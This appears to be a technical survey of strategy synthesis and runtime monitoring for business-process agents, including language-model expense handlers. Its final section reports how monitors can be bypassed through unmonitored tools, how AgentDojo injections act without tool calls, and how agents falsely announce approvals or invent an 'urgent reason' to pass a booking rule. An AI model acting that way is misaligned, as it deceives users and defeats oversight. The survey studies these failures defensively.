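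A best-effort strategy always exists, even for an unrealisable goal. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) proves this by repeatedly repairing an arbitrary strategy. Each repair takes a history after which the strategy does worse than it could and replaces the strategy from that point on. The limit of these repairs is a best-effort strategy. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) notes that computing one for LTLf is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case complexity is the same as for ordinary synthesis.

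But if the traveller never answers, the best-effort handler keeps asking and the claim never gets a decision. The company presumably wants a guaranteed decision and, among the strategies that guarantee one, the best possible chance of approval. No strategy is best in this sense, because any handler that guarantees a decision must give up after some number n of ignored requests. One that gives up after n + 1 also guarantees a decision, and it gets approval for some travellers who answer only the last request. The existence theorem still holds, because it compares all strategies and not only those that guarantee a decision. The company has to set a limit on the number of requests. If the limit is three, the handler should ask up to three times, approve the claim if the documents arrive and deny it if they don't.

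Cao and colleagues handle unrealisable specifications differently, by splitting the specification into weighted objectives and looking for a strategy that achieves as much as possible. Which strategy achieves the most depends on when the agent has to commit to particular objectives. Their example is a robot that visits rooms, but the same choice arises for an agent that needs five receipts. It can get the hotel receipt for certain, or it can ask a travel agency that will send either the flight and train receipts or the taxi and restaurant receipts. If the agent must commit in advance to the receipts it will get, it should choose the hotel receipt, because it can't know which two the agency will send. If only the final result counts, it should ask the agency, which always sends two.

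They also define an incremental version, in which the strategy must maximise what it can still guarantee after every history. If "decide" and "approve" are objectives of equal weight, a handler that has received the documents must approve, because this achieves both. However, the handler does not have to ask for the documents in the first place, because at the start it can guarantee only one of the two objectives, and denying at once achieves one. Best-effort synthesis rules out denying at once because it also compares how strategies perform with helpful travellers, not only in the worst case.

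All these variants are also 2EXPTIME-complete. Cao and colleagues tested their tool on specifications they built from competition benchmarks, and it solved a large fraction of them within the time limit. The incremental version was about as fast as the others and sometimes faster.

### Leaving the choice to the agent

A synthesised strategy leaves nothing for a language-model handler to decide. A company that uses such a handler probably wants its judgement on most claims and only wants to rule out unacceptable decisions. De Giacomo and colleagues note in their Dagstuhl report that this requires the entire set of strategies compatible with the norms, not just one that reaches a goal. A maximally permissive strategy represents this set, and the agent chooses from it during execution.

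This is straightforward for safety rules. The rule against approval without documents leads to this list:

| Position | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| no documents | ask, deny |
| documents | ask, approve, deny |

A strategy obeys the rule if and only if it always chooses from this list. The list's two lines therefore describe infinitely many strategies, and adding any other action would permit a breach. In larger games, the algorithm must also exclude positions from which the environment can force a breach later. It removes these positions one by one, along with every action that might lead to them, until none remain.

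*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) confirms that a maximally permissive strategy exists for every safety formula, and that computing it has the same worst-case time complexity as general synthesis. If the rule only relates each situation to the next one, the computation takes time linear in the number of transitions in the game. The rule about documents has this form once the position records whether they have arrived. The paper's method removes all disallowed transitions and then optimises the agent's performance among those that remain. A language model could replace the learning algorithm, and the rule would still hold however badly the model chose, as long as it could only choose from the remaining transitions.

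"Eventually decide" is harder. In the position "no documents", denying reaches the goal at once, and asking does no harm because the handler can still deny later. If the list allows both, a handler may ask forever and never decide. If the list forbids asking, it excludes good strategies, such as asking twice and then deciding. A list of allowed actions for each position cannot rule out endless requests without also ruling out harmless ones.

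Zhu and De Giacomo (2022), in *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications*, point out that the results for safety do not carry over to goals of this kind. But they prove that maximally permissive strategies exist for reachability goals and for LTLf in general, and show that state-of-the-art tools can compute them with little more effort than a single strategy.

Companies can often avoid the difficulty by limiting how many requests the handler may make. If the limit is three, each position also records how many requests the handler has made, and "ask" disappears from the list after the third. The handler must act in every round of the game, so it then has to decide. A real agent can do nothing, so the company also needs a time limit and a rule for what the system does when time runs out.

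### Planning within a frame

A company that only wants to know how to continue one particular claim may not need to solve the whole game. It can use automated planning, which searches for actions that lead from the current situation to a goal, given the preconditions and effects of each action. A classical planner assumes that every action has one predictable result and returns a sequence of actions. Planners that allow several possible results may look for a strong plan, which succeeds whatever happens and corresponds to a winning strategy, or for a strong cyclic plan, which may repeat an action and relies on it working eventually. For example, a strong cyclic plan could be to keep asking for the documents until they arrive and then approve the claim.

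Acitelli, Alman, Maggi and Marrella apply planning to business processes in *Achieving framed autonomy in AI-augmented business process management systems through automated planning* (2025). Calvanese and colleagues cite it in their workshop paper as a source for framed autonomy.

In principle, a planner can respect a frame of temporal rules by tracking each rule's automaton along with the state of the claim, and accepting only plans that leave every automaton in a permitted final state. For a claim without documents, a classical planner with approval as its goal would return "ask, send, approve". This plan obeys the rule, but the traveller has to send the documents, so the plan proves only that approval is still possible if the traveller cooperates.

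If the documents do not arrive, the system can plan again from the new situation. It will find the same plan after every ignored request, so replanning can also go on forever. If the frame limits the handler to three requests, the planner finds no plan for approval once the traveller has ignored the third. The system then needs a fallback goal, such as reaching any decision, which the handler meets by denying the claim.

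## What can be guaranteed when several agents pursue their own goals?

In the game between handler and traveller, the traveller was part of the environment, so a winning strategy for the handler had to succeed even if the traveller sabotaged the claim, whereas real travellers want their money. An agent that can rely on what the others want can guarantee more, but the guarantee fails if the others behave differently. De Giacomo and colleagues work out what a company can prove when the agents in a business process have their own goals.

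### An agentic process

An agentic process consists of a process specification Γ, a set of agents, and a goal for each agent. Γ is a set of traces, and so is each goal. Each agent controls its own actions and may do nothing. In this model, the environment controls everything else, including the quality of the documents and the movement of the claim from step to step, which software handles in a company. The environment may use only strategies that comply with Γ whatever the agents do.

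For the expense process, Γ is a conjunction of 18 LTL formulas, such as □(submit → ○label), which puts the labelling step directly after submission. With "assess" for a claim on the handler's desk and "good" for good documents, the goals are:

> traveller: ◇approved
> handler: □(assess ∧ good → ◇approved) ∧ □(assess ∧ ¬good → ◇(denied ∨ submit))
> manager: ◇(approved ∨ denied)

Once every agent and the environment have a strategy, together they produce exactly one trace, called the play. Let Σ₋ᵢ be a set of strategy combinations for all agents except agent i. The strategies with which agent i enforces its goal Gᵢ against them are

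> ENFᵢ(Gᵢ, Σ₋ᵢ) = { σᵢ | play(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ, σₑ) ∈ Gᵢ for every σ₋ᵢ in Σ₋ᵢ and every permitted environment strategy σₑ }

This set shrinks as the other agents' options grow. If the others may do anything, only the handler can enforce its goal, by approving good documents and denying or returning poor ones. The traveller can't, because the handler and the manager may each deny the claim. The manager can't either, because it can't force a decision on a claim that never arrives.

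The published formulas need a small repair. One keeps every event in place when nobody acts, another moves a submitted claim to labelling immediately, and a third allows only one event at a time. If nobody acts at the moment of submission, the environment cannot satisfy all three. No environment strategy then complies with Γ in every case, so every agent strategy vacuously enforces every goal. The same happens if the traveller chooses both labels simultaneously. Dropping the first formula for events and limiting each agent to one action at a time fixes both problems. The first formula can be dropped for events because other formulas already keep a claim in place at the three decision points. What follows assumes both changes.

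### Central control

In the first of the three settings, a single controller prescribes a strategy for every agent and looks for combinations of strategies that achieve all the goals together. The plan described at the start, in which the handler approves well-documented claims and the manager approves the rest, is one of infinitely many. In another, the handler returns a poorly documented claim three times before it goes to the manager.

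Every winning plan gets every claim approved, because the joint goal includes the traveller's goal. If a claim's documents never improve, the manager has to approve it, since the handler would break its own goal by doing so. A company that objects to this has to change the goals.

If the controller publishes its list of winning plans and each agent picks one independently, their choices can conflict. In one winning plan, the traveller labels every claim internal, the manager approves them all, and the handler would deny any claim it received but receives none. If the handler follows this plan while the traveller follows the one that sends well-documented claims to the handler, those claims are denied. To choose independently, each agent needs its own set of strategies, and any choice from one set must be compatible with any choice from the others. De Giacomo and colleagues call such a collection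 of sets rectangular.

### Stated assumptions about the others

In the second setting, each agent chooses for itself and has explicit assumptions about the others. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a traveller who expects the handler to approve good documents and return poor ones, and expects the manager to deny everything. They say this traveller can guarantee approval by taking the customer-facing route.

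As noted earlier, this requires a further assumption about the documents. If they are poor at every submission, the handler returns the claim forever, and the internal route ends in denial, so the traveller has no winning strategy at all. In LTL, the missing assumption is

> □◇submit → ◇(submit ∧ good)

This means that if the traveller submits infinitely often, the documents are good at least once. Returns therefore cannot continue forever, because the traveller would eventually submit good documents, which the handler approves. The customer-facing route does guarantee approval.

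The shorter formula ◇(submit ∧ good) is much stronger, although it looks equivalent. The handler might deny the claim after the first submission, so the environment can guarantee the formula only by making the documents good immediately. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) shows that deciding whether the environment can satisfy an LTL formula whatever the agent does is 2EXPTIME-complete, so checking an assumption can be as hard as synthesis.

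The published assumptions about the handler and the manager also lack temporal operators. The manager's formula is "request → denied", where "request" means that a claim is on the manager's desk. Read literally, it applies only to the first moment of the trace, when no claim can be there, so it rules nothing out. The intended formula is presumably □(request → ○denied).

Only some mistaken assumptions invalidate the guarantee. If the manager would in fact approve some claims, the traveller's strategy still works but is more restrictive than necessary. The strategy is no longer guaranteed to work if the handler denies poor documents instead of returning them.

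### How an assumption becomes part of the goal

Synthesis algorithms need a condition on traces, but an assumption about another agent is a set of strategies. The implication mentioned for the single-agent case closes this gap. With Θᵢ for agent i's assumptions, it is

> ENFᵢ(Gᵢ, Θᵢ) = ENFᵢ(CNS₋ᵢ(Θᵢ) → Gᵢ)

Here CNS₋ᵢ(Θᵢ) is the set of traces that the others could produce with strategies from Θᵢ. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025), in *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions*, prove that the two sides contain the same strategies. A strategy that reaches the goal against all the assumed opponents reaches it on every trace it can produce within CNS₋ᵢ(Θᵢ), and traces outside that set satisfy the implication automatically. Conversely, a strategy that guarantees the implication reaches the goal against all the assumed opponents, because play against them produces only traces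 inside the set. They find this somewhat surprising, because the set does not record which of the opponents' strategies produced each trace.

A trace on which the other agents reach their goals does not necessarily belong to CNS₋ᵢ(Θᵢ). Suppose a handler returns a well-documented claim, receives it again with good documents and then approves it. The trace satisfies the handler's goal because the claim was eventually approved. But no winning handler strategy could have produced it, because the traveller might have done nothing after the return. Aminof and colleagues show that a trace is consistent with some winning strategy for an agent exactly if it satisfies the agent's goal and the agent could still enforce that goal after every finite prefix of the trace.

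This gives an algorithm:

1. Translate the other agent's goal into a deterministic automaton on infinite traces.
2. For each state, solve a game to find out whether that agent can still enforce its goal from there.
3. Redirect all transitions out of the losing states to a rejecting dead end. The automaton now accepts exactly the traces that the agent's winning strategies can produce.
4. Do this for every other agent, combine the results with the automaton for Gᵢ as in the implication, and solve one last game for agent i.

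The third step hardly enlarges the automaton, so an assumption can itself contain assumptions without adding another exponential, and the whole problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to arbitrary nesting. It also allows agents to make conflicting assumptions about the same agent. For example, the traveller may assume that the manager denies everything while the handler assumes that the manager approves everything. The nesting must end, however, so an assumption may not refer back to itself, as it would if the traveller and the handler each knew the other's goals, knew that the other knew theirs, and so on without end.

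### When each agent expects the others to do their best

The third setting requires this circularity. The company states no assumptions, and each agent expects only that the others will pursue their own goals within the process. For winning strategies, the allowed sets would have to satisfy Σᵢ = ENFᵢ(Gᵢ, Σ₋ᵢ) for every agent at once. De Giacomo and colleagues note that these equations can have any number of solutions, including none.

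Starting with all strategies and applying the equations repeatedly never reaches a solution for the expense process. The traveller and the manager cannot enforce their goals against everything the others might do, so their sets become empty in the first round. Every strategy wins vacuously against an empty set of opponents, so in the next round all three sets contain every strategy again, and the cycle repeats. Aminof and colleagues (2026) warn that such oscillation can occur in general, because a larger set of opponents leaves fewer winning strategies. The equations for the expense process have only two solutions, and neither is usable, because one leaves the traveller with no allowed strategy and the other leaves the manager with none.

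De Giacomo and colleagues therefore use best-effort strategies, which always exist. The equations become Σᵢ = BEᵢ(Gᵢ, Σ₋ᵢ), where BEᵢ contains the strategies that no other strategy of agent i strictly dominates. Dominance now takes into account every permitted environment strategy and every remaining strategy of the other agents. The algorithm starts with all strategies, removes the dominated ones for every agent, and repeats the comparison with those that remain:

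| Agent | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|
| traveller | labels every claim, either way | labels well-documented claims customer-facing, others either way |
| handler | approves good documents, denies or returns poor ones | unchanged |
| manager | decides every claim received, either way | unchanged |

In the first round, either label might succeed, depending on the handler and the manager, so the only traveller strategies eliminated are those that leave a claim unlabelled. By the second round, every remaining handler strategy approves good documents, while some remaining manager strategies would deny them. The customer-facing label is therefore strictly better for good documents, even when the trip is purely internal. A third round eliminates no more strategies.

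De Giacomo and colleagues reach a different result for poor documents. They write that the traveller chooses the internal route because denying a poorly documented claim secures the handler's goal better than returning it. But the goal they give the handler does not distinguish denial from return, so a handler who returns such claims remains in the set. Against this handler, the customer-facing label leads to approval if the documents improve, even if the manager would have denied the claim. The internal label is better against a handler who denies poor documents and a manager who approves them. Neither label dominates, so both remain. The published result follows if the handler's goal requires poorly documented claims to end in denial.

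Because of this difference, the company cannot prove that every claim will reach a decision under the published goals. The traveller may keep choosing the customer-facing route and the handler may keep returning the claim, even though all three agents do their best.

Removing strategies one by one would never finish, because there are infinitely many. They can also form endless chains. For example, a handler who asks for documents n times does worse than one who asks n + 1 times. *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games* (2013) builds on Dietmar Berwanger's extension of repeated elimination to infinite games. It shows that finding the strategies that survive elimination takes about as much computation as finding Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no agent gains by changing only its own. In the 2026 framework, the number of elimination steps is polynomial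 in the number of agents and the size of the game board, but the board can be doubly exponential in the length of the formulas.

### Four problems and their cost

De Giacomo and colleagues study four computational problems:

| Problem | What the algorithm determines | Worst-case complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Realisability | whether a winning strategy exists | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Synthesis | an actual strategy, winning or best-effort | 2EXPTIME-complete |
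| Model checking | whether every trace that the allowed strategies can produce satisfies a further property φ | 2EXPTIME-complete in the process, goals and assumptions; PSPACE-complete in φ |
| Guardrailing | whether the history so far still fits an allowed strategy | as for model checking; afterwards linear in the length of the history |

Realisability doesn't arise in the third setting, because a best-effort strategy always exists.

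Model checking here covers fewer traces than the earlier check of the expense net, which had to allow for anything the agents might do. If all three agents follow strategies that survive the elimination, a claim with good documents at its first submission always ends in approval. This is not guaranteed if the agents act arbitrarily. Even under the surviving strategies, a claim may never reach a decision, because it can be returned endlessly.

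For winning strategies, Aminof and colleagues reduce model checking to realisability by adding an agent that has no actions. They give this agent the goal φ and let it assume that all the others keep to their specifications. Its only strategy is to do nothing, which enforces φ if and only if every possible trace satisfies φ.

Their paper, presented in Lisbon in July 2026, gives full proofs for winning strategies where De Giacomo and colleagues give proof sketches. Neither paper reports an implementation. Current LTLf synthesis tools are encouragingly fast, but they solve games for one agent on finite traces. The multi-agent constructions use automata on infinite traces and must solve games for each agent in turn, so their performance in practice is unknown.

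### Which agent caused the breach?

A guardrail is the set of strategies an agent is allowed to follow. If the company requires the handler to follow a winning strategy for its goal, the guardrail comes down to this:

| Claim with the handler | approve | deny | return | do nothing for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good documents | allowed | breach | breach | allowed |
| poor documents | breach | allowed | allowed | allowed |

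An ordinary monitor for the handler's goal reports nothing after the history "submission with good documents, customer-facing, return", because approval is still possible. The guardrail monitor does report a breach, because no winning strategy returns a well-documented claim.

The history is also a minimal violation. Before the return, it was compatible with a handler strategy that would approve the claim next. Had the handler followed that strategy, the history would have remained compatible with the guardrail, whatever the other agents did in that round. The handler's last move therefore caused the breach, and no other agent could have caused it.

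An algorithm builds the monitor by taking the automaton for the traces that the allowed strategies can produce and marking every state from which no acceptable trace continues. A history is in breach as soon as it reaches a marked state. Each new event requires one transition, so once the monitor is built, checking a history takes time linear in its length. Building the automaton can take doubly exponential time and produce doubly exponentially many states. Without a monitor, checking even an empty history is as hard as synthesis, because an empty history is compliant exactly if an allowed strategy exists.

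The monitor reads only the trace. Aminof and colleagues make no assumption about how an agent decides and allow for agents based on machine learning, so the method also applies to a language-model handler with an unknown strategy. They describe a manager who gives each agent a task but expects the agent's biases to lead it to pursue a slightly different one. The manager can specify how the agent is likely to behave and then check the whole system against that specification.

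Without a deadline, the monitor can't detect a handler who leaves a claim untouched forever, since the handler might still approve it tomorrow.

One agent's breach can also disable another agent's guardrail. In the second setting, the traveller must always choose the customer-facing route as long as the handler approves well-documented claims. If the handler returns such a claim, this condition no longer holds, and the traveller's guardrail is satisfied whatever the traveller does next. The traveller can then label the claim internal without triggering an alarm. After the first breach, the company should stop the case or give the remaining agents new guardrails.

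Software errors can also distort the attribution of responsibility. De Giacomo and colleagues compare the history only with environment strategies that comply with Γ. If the system mistakenly sends a customer-facing claim to the manager, no such strategy could have produced the history, so their definition makes all three agents responsible. Aminof and colleagues avoid this by treating the environment as one more agent with its own specification. A company that uses De Giacomo and colleagues' definition should check the history against Γ before assigning responsibility.

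### Logics for what agents can ensure

The set ENFᵢ is one way to express that an agent can ensure something. Logicians have more general languages for this. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, has an operator for groups of agents. The formula

> ⟨⟨traveller, manager⟩⟩ ◇approved

means that these two agents have strategies that lead to approval whatever everyone else does. It is true in the expense process, since the traveller can label the claim internal and the manager can approve it. With only the traveller in the brackets it is false. With the handler and the manager it is also false, because the traveller may never label the claim. An algorithm can check such formulas by the same backward computation as in synthesis, with the group as the player. The time is proportional to the size of the game multiplied by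 the length of the formula.

ATL is cheap because each group operator applies to a single temporal operator. The first half of the handler's goal then has to look like this:

> ⟨⟨handler⟩⟩ □(assess ∧ good → ⟨⟨handler⟩⟩ ◇approved)

This is true even if the handler never decides anything, because the handler could always still approve. The inner operator lets the handler switch to a new strategy, so the formula describes what the handler could do, not what one strategy achieves. The extension ATL* lets a single group operator cover the whole goal, but its model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete.

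Neither version lets a formula restrict the other agents to certain strategies. Strategy Logic does, because it treats strategies as variables. It can express, for example, that the traveller has a strategy that leads to approval against every handler and every manager whose own strategies enforce certain goals. It can also express that a combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. However, its model checking is non-elementary, which means that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the running time. The number needed grows with the number of times the formula alternates between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy".

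| Language | Can it restrict the other agents' strategies? | Cost of model checking |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | no | polynomial in the size of the game and the formula |
| ATL* | no | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy Logic | yes, in general | non-elementary in the formula |
| nested ENF expressions | yes, by the goals they enforce | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The complexities are not directly comparable, because the first row is for a game board that already exists, whereas the last includes building the board from formulas. Aminof and colleagues considered Strategy Logic and found that, even in the simple case where all agents move at the same time, the resulting algorithm would have exponentially higher complexity than their own. For a company that wants to state assumptions about its agents but does not need equilibria, the ENF expressions look like the better compromise.

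Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, use "strategy logics" for a family of languages for describing the strategies of agents and coalitions. The computation these logics require limits their use. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* proposes having a language model suggest strategies, which a conventional model checker then verifies, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false guarantee.

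### When agents see only part of the process

De Giacomo and colleagues assume that every agent observes the complete trace. Calvanese and colleagues, a group that shares two authors with the first, expect that agents in a distributed process may see only part of what the others do.

A proof that assumes full observation can be wrong when an agent observes only part of the process. For example, the handler can no longer enforce its goal if it can't tell forged receipts from genuine ones. A guardrail computed for full observation would also make the handler responsible for approving a forged receipt that looked genuine.

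For a single agent with a partial view, an algorithm can find a strategy by tracking everything the agent considers possible. No algorithm can do this in general for two or more agents with different views. Aminof and colleagues (2025) summarise the known results for agents that cooperate on a shared goal, where strategy synthesis is non-elementary if the agents' views form a hierarchy and undecidable otherwise.

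Pnueli and Rosner published the undecidability result in 1990. The idea of the proof is to make two agents carry out a computation that neither can fake:

- Each agent receives requests that the other cannot see. At each request, it must write down the next step of a given Turing machine's computation.
- The specification compares the two outputs. If both agents are at the same step, they must have written the same thing. If one is a step ahead, its output must follow correctly from the other's.
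- Neither agent knows how far the other has got, so a false step could always be exposed. Both have to write down the true computation.
- The specification also forbids writing down a step in which the machine stops.

The agents can satisfy all these requirements if and only if the machine runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine. The argument fails under full observation, because each agent could adjust its output to what the other has written. Model checking for ATL also becomes undecidable if agents have partial views and may use everything they remember.

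A hierarchy would require, for example, that the manager sees everything the handler sees, and the handler sees everything the traveller sees. The expense process is not hierarchical if only the traveller knows the true purpose of the trip and only the manager knows the state of the budget. An algorithm can instead search for strategies with a fixed amount of memory, since there are finitely many. If it finds none, a strategy with more memory might still exist.

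The most practical remedy is probably for the company to have all agents read the same case record. They would then fully observe whatever the record contains, and the 2026 theorems would apply to properties and strategies that depend only on that. Confidentiality may prevent the company from putting everything in the record, and the record won't show whether a receipt is forged.

### Dividing freedom between agents

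Even with full observation, there may be several ways to set the guardrails. For example, two purchasing agents might share a budget of 10,000 euros and each place one order at the same moment. Each agent's only goal is to keep the total within the budget. If the first agent may spend up to 7,000 euros, the second can guarantee the goal by spending up to 3,000. If the second may spend up to 3,000, the first can guarantee it by spending up to 7,000. These limits therefore solve the equations for winning strategies, as do limits of 5,000 each, or 10,000 for one agent and zero for the other.

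All these solutions are Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither agent can gain freedom without the other losing some. De Giacomo and colleagues leave open which criterion should decide between the solutions, and name a fair balance of freedom as a problem for future work. Freedom is harder to divide equally than a budget because most strategy sets are infinite, so counting strategies doesn't help. An agent may also have many allowed strategies but few useful ones.

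For best-effort strategies, De Giacomo and colleagues state that the equations have a single maximal solution, which would remove the need to choose one. The budget example casts doubt on this. Ordering nothing dominates every other order because it keeps the total within the budget in more cases, so repeated elimination leaves both agents with only the option of buying nothing. But the limits of 7,000 and 3,000 euros also satisfy the best-effort equations, because every order within them achieves the goal and none dominates another. These limits give both agents more freedom. Elimination therefore produces a definite result, but not necessarily the one with the most freedom. If the company added a minimum purchase of 4,000 euros to each agent's goal, elimination would leave each agent with an order for exactly 4,000 euros, and neither could spend the remaining 2,000 euros of the budget.

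## What can be enforced while a language-model agent is running?

Although a company can compute the strategies that an expense handler may follow, a language model in that role is not guaranteed to choose one of them. But the model depends on other software to act. To deny a claim, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as deny(claim 1041), and the claim stays open until the claims system executes that request. A monitor between the model and the claims system can read each call and either pass it on or refuse it.

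A monitor can enforce rules without a model of how the language model decides, because the agent may propose any call and the monitor stops those that would break a rule. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) gave two Gemini models customer-service tasks from SOPBench, a benchmark in which written procedures permit some requests and forbid others. With the procedures only in the prompt, the stronger model handled 94 per cent of the forbidden requests correctly and the weaker one 45 per cent. With a monitor, both handled 98 per cent correctly.

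### What the monitor has to see

The guarantee covers only the actions that pass through the monitor. If a payment agent can also run shell commands or log in to the bank's website, a rule on the payment tool doesn't stop it from paying by another route. The guarantee also requires that the agent can't change the monitor, its rules or its record of earlier calls.

Amazon Web Services sells a checkpoint of this kind under the name Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. A gateway receives the agent's tool calls and evaluates each one against rules in Cedar, an authorisation language that refuses any request that no rule permits. The gateway does not check calls to tools that the agent can reach without it. Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it can catch split claims only if another system supplies a running total.

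An agent can cause harm without making a tool call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in emails and other material the agent reads. Of the attacks their monitor missed, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others took effect in its written reply. Similarly, a handler breaks no rule about tool calls if it tells a traveller "your claim is approved" while the monitor blocks the approval.

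The monitor also has to see the events that a rule mentions before it decides. Under the rule "no payment before approval", it will block a legitimate payment if the manager approved the claim by telephone, and it will allow an improper one if the manager has withdrawn the approval in a system the monitor can't read. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Agent-C, that lets rules query the current state of the tools. When a customer-service agent is about to issue a refund, Agent-C looks up how the customer originally paid. The paper assumes that no other process changes the tools' state, which is a strong assumption if several agents work on the same accounts.

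Events that appear only in free text are harder to monitor. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, the labeller, to turn the user's request and free-text tool outputs into events that a monitor can process. The monitor checks these events deterministically, but the labeller that produces them is not deterministic. In one test domain, with GPT-4.1 as labeller, the estimated chance that an agent would complete a task correctly three times in a row was 80 per cent. With each of five open-weight models as labeller, it was between 2 and 7 per cent. The same agent without any monitor completed at least 33 per cent of the tasks correctly five times in a row, so a monitor that misreads events can be much worse than none. In a second domain, the choice of labeller made little difference, and a small model that Anand and colleagues trained as a labeller did nearly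 as well as GPT-4.1-mini.

### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that if a monitor can only stop an execution, it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor must decide from the history so far, and it rejects a trace only by stopping the agent. When it stops the agent after some history, it rejects every trace that begins with that history, however the trace would have continued. Every rejected trace therefore has a finite beginning that is enough to reject it, so the rule the monitor enforces is a safety property.

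Not every safety property is enforceable, because the monitor must also be able to prevent the event that completes the violation. Adding a thirty-day deadline turns the duty to pay into a safety property, but the monitor can't stop the deadline from passing, and stopping the agent makes payment even less likely. A deadline therefore lets a monitor detect that a duty has failed, but not enforce it.

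Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied more powerful monitors, which they called edit automata, that can suppress or insert actions as well as stop the run. Suppose every payment must eventually have an entry in the ledger. A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce this, because the agent may never submit the entry after the payment has gone out. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent submits the entry, then release both in the right order. If the agent never submits the entry, the monitor never releases the payment, so the rule still holds.

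This works only for actions that the monitor can delay or perform itself. A language-model agent usually waits for the result of a call before it continues, so a monitor that delays a payment would have to return "payment queued", and the agent would have to handle that reply. Inserting the ledger entry is simpler because the payment determines its contents, but the monitor has no information from which to derive a decision on a claim. It also cannot enforce "every submitted claim gets a decision" by delaying the submission until the decision exists, because the handler needs the submission to decide.

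Xiao and colleagues use a limited form of editing in their system, ContrAgent. A rule can redirect a forbidden call to a safe alternative or pass the case to a person. The monitor can also withhold a tool's output from the agent, but this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

### Blocking the "finished" action

The end of a case is also an event, and often one that the monitor controls. Many agents end their work with a special call, such as done. The duty ◇pay, which a monitor cannot enforce by stopping the agent, then has a useful substitute:

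> (¬done) W pay

This precedence constraint forbids the agent from finishing before it has paid. The monitor enforces it by refusing the action "done" until the agent has paid, so the company never records a case as finished when the payment is missing.

However, an agent that never calls done also satisfies the rule. It can look up the same claim repeatedly until it reaches its limit on tool calls, and the traveller still hasn't been paid. In practice, every system needs a way to end a session while duties are still open. In MENTOR's tests on the MANTRA benchmark, each agent could make 40 tool calls per task, and after 25 the monitor accepted done even if a duty was still open. ContrAgent reminds the agent of open duties at the end of the session and records a failure if they remain open.

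When the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, Agent-C checks whether the specification allows the trace to end there. If so, the run ends in a safe state; otherwise, it ends in an error state. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends in a safe state complies with the whole specification. For runs that end in an error state, they prove only that each call left a compliant continuation possible, and the agent may have stopped before carrying it out. A company would presumably have a person complete these cases.

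### Deciding whether a call may go ahead

Rules in Agent-C relate tool calls to each other and to the data they carry. For example, a shop's customer-service agent may open an order only if it has already identified the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. The system keeps a trace of every call with its arguments, its output and the relevant tool state. For each new call, it combines the trace, the call and all the rules into one formula and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy it. The call goes ahead only if the solver finds one within its two-minute limit.

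Agent-C can intervene while an open-weight model is writing, because it has access to the model's token probabilities. It discards the tokens of the refused call and lets the model continue from the point before it. Commercial models don't give this access, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. Both methods enforce the same rules, but the first wastes fewer tokens. In a test on shop tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote about 18 rejected tokens per invocation with the first method and 257 with the second. It also completed 42 per cent of the tasks with the first method, compared with 37 per cent with the second.

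MENTOR computes more of the answer in advance. Anand and colleagues explain it with a company's manual for booking business trips, which contains three rules:

- The agent must check the distance before any booking.
- It may not book flights for distances below 500 kilometres.
- It may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

An algorithm turns the temporal rules into a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. At each position in the game, a strategy template marks a tool as unsafe if using it would violate a rule immediately or make a violation unavoidable, and as progressing if using it would advance an outstanding duty. The agent may use any tool that isn't unsafe.

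Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and mentions no urgent reason. The run in the paper goes as follows:

1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call because nobody has checked the distance, quotes the rule and suggests the call that checks it.
2. The agent tries to book a flight, and MENTOR blocks this for the same reason.
3. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 kilometres. Flights are now allowed.
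4. The agent tries to book a business-class flight. The template would accept a flight at this point, but it only considers which tool the agent uses. A separate check of the arguments finds no urgent reason, so MENTOR blocks the call. An SMT solver searches for permitted arguments, and MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy.
5. The agent books the economy flight. The booking system confirms it, which closes the duty, and the agent may finish.

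The agent could easily evade the manual if it could supply the urgent reason itself. In Anand and colleagues' tests, agents without a monitor often invented one after the booking system rejected business class. MENTOR accepts only a reason the user gave in the original request. It also tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago doesn't permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

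If the company runs the model itself, MENTOR can also change the model's next-token probabilities. It sets the probability to zero for tokens that can only lead to an unsafe tool, and raises it for tokens that begin a progressing call. The increase grows each time the agent puts the call off. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because two individually acceptable arguments can form a forbidden combination.

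In ContrAgent, each rule is a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet while the assumption holds. One contract requires approval before any refund and limits the refund to 42 dollars. If the agent proposes 50 dollars after an approval, the guarantee fails and the monitor blocks the call before any money moves. The assumption and the guarantee are both LTLf formulas. The monitor updates what remains of each formula after every event, much as the three-state automaton for the payment rule did, so the time per call doesn't grow with the length of the trace. With between 38 and 65 contracts, a typical check took about a tenth of a millisecond. Agent-C was slower, raising the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds on ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B.

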